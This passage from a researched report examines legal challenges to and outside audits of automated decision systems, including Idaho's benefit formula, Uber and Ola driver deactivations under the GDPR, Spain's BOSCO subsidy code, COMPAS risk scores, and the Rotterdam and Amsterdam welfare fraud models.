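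The state abolished this review. Under the procedure that replaced it, a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No law or regulation defined that phrase, so managers used their own judgement, and they refused requests without giving reasons. At a later hearing, the officer could send a case back but not change the budget.

Participants also had trouble proving mistakes in their assessments. The assessor scored their abilities in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. Winmill held that this made errors impossible to prove. He suggested releasing only the relevant pages, under an order to keep them confidential.

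In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the formula, defining "health and safety", making the booklet usable in appeals, and finding a suitable representative for every participant who appealed. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* describes a later agreement under which participants got copies of their booklets, clearer notices and a written standard. The state also agreed to let the public inspect and copy its budget methods.

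### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under the GDPR before the EU's top court had confirmed that the regulation contains a right to an explanation. The drivers worked mostly in London and had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, nobody at Uber spoke to these drivers or heard their side.

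Drivers also asked how the companies assigned rides, set fares and calculated ratings and fraud scores. They wanted this partly to correct individual mistakes, but in the Ola case they also argued that they needed the data to organise and bargain collectively (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

The first rulings, in March 2021, gave the drivers part of what they wanted. The Amsterdam district court found that Ola had made automated deductions from one driver's earnings, which entitled him to stronger protection. It also ordered Uber to disclose data about the alleged fraud. But it accepted that Uber's fraud checks involved meaningful human intervention, according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner worked for the drivers. Uber had said that an operational risk team decided whether to end a driver's access (EU Law Analysis, 2021). If that was right, the drivers had no right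 to be told the logic behind the deactivations.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a separate judgment that went further, treating deactivations as solely automated and ordering Uber to restore the accounts within a week. The court apparently ruled by default, without hearing a defence, so the judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

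On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding about Uber's fraud checks. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had said that software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and that two members of the risk team then investigated and made the final decision. The judges found that Uber had not shown the team's review to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver before deciding.

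The drivers won this point because the judges expected Uber to prove that its reviews were real. The drivers had never seen the team at work, so they could not have won the point by themselves. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later took a similar approach to credit scores.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) writes that the companies had to disclose which factors the system used and how it weighted them "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not everything. The drivers' lawyer, quoted by TaxiPoint, said the court had treated assigning rides, calculating fares, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating them as automated decisions. The court granted most of the requests and rejected one driver's.

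Metikoš calls this a partial victory, because the court limited the right to decisions that were solely automated. An Austrian authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company whose staff genuinely considered each case would not have to explain its software, even if the software largely determined their decisions.

Six months after the appeal ruling, the district court found that Uber had not complied with it in the case of two deactivated drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The appeal ruling had entitled drivers to information they could use to check the accusations against them, but it had not settled whether the accusations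 were true.

### The fine for Uber's automated deactivations

Another group of drivers went to a regulator instead. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the French human rights league, filed a collective complaint for them with CNIL, France's data protection authority (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

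In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a third fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, reports that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation and that the events took place between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human involvement, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber has appealed.

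According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. The courts will have to decide whether Uber automated permanent deactivations.

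If the fine stands, it will be because Uber let computers make decisions that the GDPR reserves for people and also explained those decisions badly. A clearer message to each driver would have fixed only the poor explanations. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action.

### The source code of Spain's energy subsidy

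Spain gives households in need a discount on their electricity bills. A government computer program called BOSCO checks whether applicants meet the legal definition of a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. Configuration errors in the program reportedly affected thousands of vulnerable people.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical documentation in 2018, according to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*. It went to court for the source code rather than to contest any one household's refusal. The government resisted disclosure, partly on grounds of intellectual property. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the foundation's appeal.

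On 11 September 2025, Spain's Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges weighed the legal limits on access against the public's right to information and held that the government must provide the code. They treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. In Houston, the judge had let SAS keep its secrets as long as the district stopped relying on them. A government can hardly stop checking who qualifies for a subsidy, so disclosure was the more practical remedy in Spain.

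Source code is unusually informative in a case like this because the law already defines the right answer. Suppose a law grants a discount to anyone who has a low income or receives a minimum pension, but a programmer has written "and" instead of "or". The program refuses a pensioner whose income is slightly too high. She might well give up if she were given the accurate explanation that her income exceeds the limit. Someone who compared the code with the law would find the error at once and know that it affected every pensioner in her position.

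A bank's formula is less revealing than BOSCO's code, because no law fixes how much a default should count. Even BOSCO's code would not show that the government had the wrong income on file for a particular household. The judgment opened the program to inspection seven years after Civio's request, but someone would still need to identify the households that the program wrongly refused and correct their cases.

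### What helped, and how much

| | Houston | Idaho | Uber and Ola | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General, and insufficient | Its absence blocked the cuts | Ordered on appeal for most requests | Not the aim |
| Input data | Incomplete, so nobody could check a score | Revealed errors in the records behind the formula | Ordered, so that drivers could check it | Not the aim |
| Formula or code | Secret, so the scores could not justify dismissal | Released during the case | Main factors and weights only | Ordered in full |
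| Human review | Disputed whether it was independent | Had raised 62 percent of budgets | Uber could not show that it was real | Not at issue |
| Who organised the case | A union | A civil liberties group | A union | A foundation |

Explanations mattered most in these cases when people had not been given them. In Idaho, the duty to give reasons stopped the cuts long before anyone had examined the formula. In Amsterdam, the right to an explanation allowed the drivers to take their case to court. But these records contain no example of someone who received an accurate explanation, used it to find a mistake in the decision and had the decision reversed for that reason. Such cases may well exist, but they would probably end with a phone call or a corrected file and never reach a judge.

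In Idaho, the formula was easy to read but the records behind it were poor, so the data were more useful than the formula. In Houston, the expert had a better view of the code, but that was not enough without the remaining rules and data. For BOSCO, the code is the natural place to look for errors that affect whole groups of applicants. The material outsiders need depends on where the mistake is, which they often don't know when they ask.

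Expert witnesses helped turn this material into an argument. The Houston expert's most useful contribution was his failure, which showed that a teacher had no chance of succeeding. In Idaho, the two sides' experts disagreed so much about how to repair the formula that Winmill declined to choose between them and told the sides to work out a plan together. Much of the damaging evidence there came from the state's own research analyst, who had to answer the participants' lawyers under oath. An explanation does not give a bank customer the same chance to question the bank's statistician, for example about how many records he discarded.

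Human review could change individual decisions, as Idaho's old procedure did, but only if the reviewer was free to disagree with the software. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the EVAAS scores. The district denied this policy, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides for a trial. If the teachers were right, the scores had influenced the ratings that were supposed to balance them.

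An organisation supported every case, and cost is an obvious reason. Winmill awarded the Idaho participants' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work, more than 13 times K.C.'s partly calculated yearly budget of about $30,000. He included the cost of investigating the formula, over the state's objection, because the lawyers could not have won without understanding it. Groups can also collect evidence that no individual has, and they have a reason to continue when one member gives up or settles.

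### How typical these cases are

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines GDPR disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. These cases raise questions about which decisions the right to an explanation covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance that right against competing interests. The Amsterdam drivers had to argue all three questions, and CK in Austria and the people who sued SCHUFA faced some of them. Metikoš and Ausloos expect similar questions under the AI Act, whose right to an explanation leaves much unclear.

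The Uber and Ola cases are therefore typical in what the two sides argued about, but probably not in how much support the drivers had or how far they got. Most European claimants also don't have access to the sworn testimony and exchange of documents that are standard in American lawsuits and that revealed the faults in Idaho's formula. No survey of legal cases can show how many people asked for an explanation, received a useless one and took no further action.

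Some people could not have appealed even with a perfect explanation. In Idaho, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Gathering documents took many hours, and the hearing usually took another two to four. The state did not specifically pay anyone for this work. The programme manager said "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked her how the state made sure that people without a helper could appeal.

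Other teachers left their posts without any hearing to examine whether their scores were correct. The Houston union identified twelve members who had lost permanent contracts because of low scores. All of them resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through dismissal proceedings. Dozens of other teachers accepted severance packages.

People who never learned that a computer had decided anything are the least visible group. A driver notices when Uber closes his account, but he is much less likely to notice when the system offers a good fare to somebody else, because he sees only the rides it offers him. The Amsterdam court counted assigning rides as an automated decision too, but a driver has to suspect a problem before he asks about it.

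## Outside audits of deployed systems and the access they needed

Outside auditors can collect thousands of decisions and look for errors that no affected person has suspected or complained about. The audits of COMPAS and of two Dutch welfare systems are among the best documented, and none relied on explanations written for affected people. The auditors had very different access to the systems, which largely determined what they could prove.

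### What a defendant could check

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It rated Eric Loomis high risk on all three of its scales after he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept secret how the tool weighted each factor.

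The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Loomis could at least verify the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him, and could argue that other information showed the score to be inaccurate. This would have let him find a wrong entry, but not a mistake in the calculation or a bad formula. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

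The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, though not as the deciding factor. It also required that judges receive written warnings, for example that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings give judges reasons to be careful with every score but do not help anyone tell which scores are wrong. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

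Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, had stronger evidence than Loomis. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), he noticed an error on his COMPAS form after he was refused parole, but he could not show that it had changed his score, and the refusal stood. With a published points table, he could have calculated the error's effect himself.

### Counting errors without the formula

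The news organisation ProPublica did not have the formula either when it examined COMPAS in 2016. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores and searched public records to see who had been arrested again within two years. They matched people by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

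The reporters counted medium and high scores as "higher risk". The results for the two largest groups were:

| | No new arrest, low score | No new arrest, higher score | New arrest, low score | New arrest, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk:

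Black defendants: 805 / (990 + 805) = 44.8%

White defendants: 349 / (1,139 + 349) = 23.5%

The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had given a low score to 47.7 percent of white defendants and 28.0 percent of Black defendants.

Anyone can do this calculation with each person's score, group and later outcome. It does not show what caused the difference, and it depends on good outcome data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the false positive rates. A harder problem is that an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people who reoffend than white people who do, the table misstates how often COMPAS was wrong about each group,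 and access to the formula would not correct this.

### The developer's reply

Northpointe disputed the analysis and pointed to a different measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people COMPAS rated higher risk who were arrested again. The PPV was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so by this measure a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same for both groups.

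Both sides had calculated correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a proof by Chouldechova that the measures are mathematically linked. If p is the share of a group with a new arrest (its base rate), and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, the base rate p was 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both groups, its false positive rate would still be 46 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar conflict for average scores.

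Rudin and her co-authors found that a simple model using only age was as unequal as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, since the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. So unequal false positive rates do not prove that a tool uses race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. But when a court detains someone because of a false positive, that person loses their freedom needlessly, which is a good reason to care how these errors are distributed. An explanation of how COMPAS works could not settle which measure of fairness to use.

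### Trying to infer the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out from public records whether the COMPAS formula depends on race, or on something closely related to it. Northpointe's documentation described the score as a sum in which each additional year of age lowers it by the same amount. People who have just had their first arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so on a graph of score against age they should form a straight line. But among the 100 or so such people the researchers found, the score fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

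They then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score from people's criminal records. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 in their simplest model and from 0.520 to 0.506 in their most accurate one. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race weakly at most, once age and criminal record were taken into account. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

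Rudin and colleagues attribute this result to ProPublica's assumption that age has a constant effect. ProPublica's published analysis actually sorted people into three age groups, but the middle group ran from 25 to 45, which is wide enough for some of the effect of age to look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the developer could verify their conclusions.

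They also found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score, including a man convicted of cocaine trafficking and a violent assault. Staff may have entered his record incorrectly, or COMPAS may have given it little weight. Two teams studying the same county's records could disagree about race, and neither could tell an individual mistake from a feature of the formula. Outsiders needed to see how the model worked to answer these questions.

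### Running Rotterdam's model

Journalists obtained the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations involved only documents, while in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their analysis of the system in 2023.

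*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining a model's code, a list of its 315 inputs, internal evaluations and finally the model file from the city of Rotterdam. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over such a model, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

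The model added up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so nobody could have understood it by reading it, and the journalists ran it instead. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. The model was 1.25 times as likely to put the women in the high-risk group. When they changed people's language skills, it flagged those with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as those with good Dutch. When they changed several characteristics at once, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. Some of the altered records were unrealistic, such as those of people over 60 with small children, but tests on a second, artificial dataset mostly gave similar results.

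The other files revealed problems that running the model could not. Age was the most important input, and being young counted against people, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had also written a program to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but had never used it.

Unlike ProPublica, the journalists had no data on outcomes, because Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the training data had committed fraud. They therefore could not calculate false positive rates. They could prove that the model counted being a woman against people, but not that it was wrong about women more often. The city said its own tests had found similar bias. It had already stopped using the model by early 2022, according to *Reexamining benefit recipients* in the official Algorithm Register.

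### Amsterdam's explainable model

Amsterdam designed its own system, Smart Check, to avoid such problems. It was an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model that performed almost as well as the best black boxes in laboratory comparisons. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to each label.

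The city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. But even a readable formula does not show whether it flags the wrong people more often in one group, because that depends on who applies and whose application turns out to be in order. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

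| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the past cases used in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

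Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. The city ended the project in November 2023.

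The pilot is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. If the model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of applicants, a gap of 22 percent between two groups of 800 would arise by chance almost one time in ten. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive and says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly led to more investigations. The city said it stopped because it could not rule out discrimination, and both accounts support that reason.

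Explaining the system did help people contest its inputs. Before the pilot, the city presented the inputs to a council of welfare recipients and their representatives. The council objected to several, including year of birth, and the developers removed those that might discriminate. The council also wanted the city to abandon the project. People could judge from an explanation whether a criterion was acceptable, but they needed outcome data to find out whom the model was wrong about.

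The city also used outcome data to test its caseworkers' decisions. Caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to Pulitzer Center. The city went back to relying on caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check.

### Audits published in 2026

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent audits of working public systems are still rare. It audited a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, so it could track differences between groups through each stage of recruitment and over time. Amsterdam's pilot, by contrast, lasted a few months.

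Confidentiality agreements can give auditors broad access but make their results less useful to the public. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's model for identifying children at risk. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit in 2019, and the auditors got broad access to data under a confidentiality agreement. They found that the model rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number and are probably missing from the data, so the model may fail to flag some of those who most need help. The full report remains unpublished and the 2026 paper does not name the country, so families there cannot use the findings and other researchers cannot check them.

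### How much access an audit needs

Companies often let auditors only submit inputs and see outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access is not enough. A limited number of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that there are no others. A developer who knows the test cases can also make the system behave well on them without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers recommend "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data.

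*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what queries can do. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. The Rotterdam case supports both positions. The journalists used the model file mostly to submit altered records and read the scores, which they could also have done with unlimited queries. But they needed the training data to create realistic records and to discover how few young people it included.

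Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about large AI systems, where an auditor may be looking for rare failures or hidden abilities. For decisions about individuals, outcomes matter at least as much as the model's internal workings, but the paper's categories of access do not list outcome data separately.

| Access | What auditors can establish | What they still cannot tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
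| Queries | Whether changing an input changes the result | Whether the result was right | Altered job applications sent to language models |
| Scores and later outcomes | Error rates for each group | What in the model caused them | COMPAS in Broward County |
| Model file | How any input affects the score, in as many cases as they like | Whether the score was right | Rotterdam |
| Documentation, code and training data | Gaps in the data and checks that nobody carried out | How the finished model treats people | Rotterdam |

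Amsterdam came closest to providing all four, but the journalists never saw individual outcomes and had to trust the city's totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on a company's servers without copying the model, or admitting them to a secure site, as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. Either would protect trade secrets, and auditors on site would not have to take the company's word for the results. New York City's hiring law requires audits, but outsiders see only a published summary.

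### What a group finding means for one person

A Black defendant in Broward County could have shown a judge that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. But this would not have shown that his own score was wrong. In the same data, police later rearrested 1,369 of the Black defendants with a higher score (63 percent) but not the other 805. When the judge had to decide, nobody could have known which group this defendant would resemble.

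COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants as higher risk. If their false positive rate had been as low as the rate for white defendants, the number would have been about 421. Even with the outcomes known, the table doesn't show which 384 or so people were affected by this inequality.

Statistics about a group could not prove that Loomis's score was wrong, and they could not prove that he was dangerous either, so the state has the same difficulty when it relies on a score. Bradley noted that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not predict the specific likelihood that he will reoffend.

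An auditor who can run the model on one person's file can say more. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that measures how far characteristics related to sex or race move each person's score. In a public dataset about income, they lowered the scores of the disadvantaged sex by an average of 7.95 points. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and two women each lost that amount. One who scored 55 would otherwise have passed, while one who scored 45 would have failed anyway. Only the first can say that her sex changed the decision. (The study trained its own models on public data, so it does not show how any employer's system behaves.)

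In Rotterdam, the city used the model's scores to choose whom to investigate, and officials then decided whether to cut those people's benefits. A woman might have been investigated only because her gender raised her score, and officials might still have found that the city was paying her too much. She would have a strong complaint about how the city selected her, but a weak one about any cut to her benefits.

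The journalists could have calculated which women in the training data would not have been placed in the high-risk group if they had been men. But the records contained no names, so the journalists could not have told any of these women.
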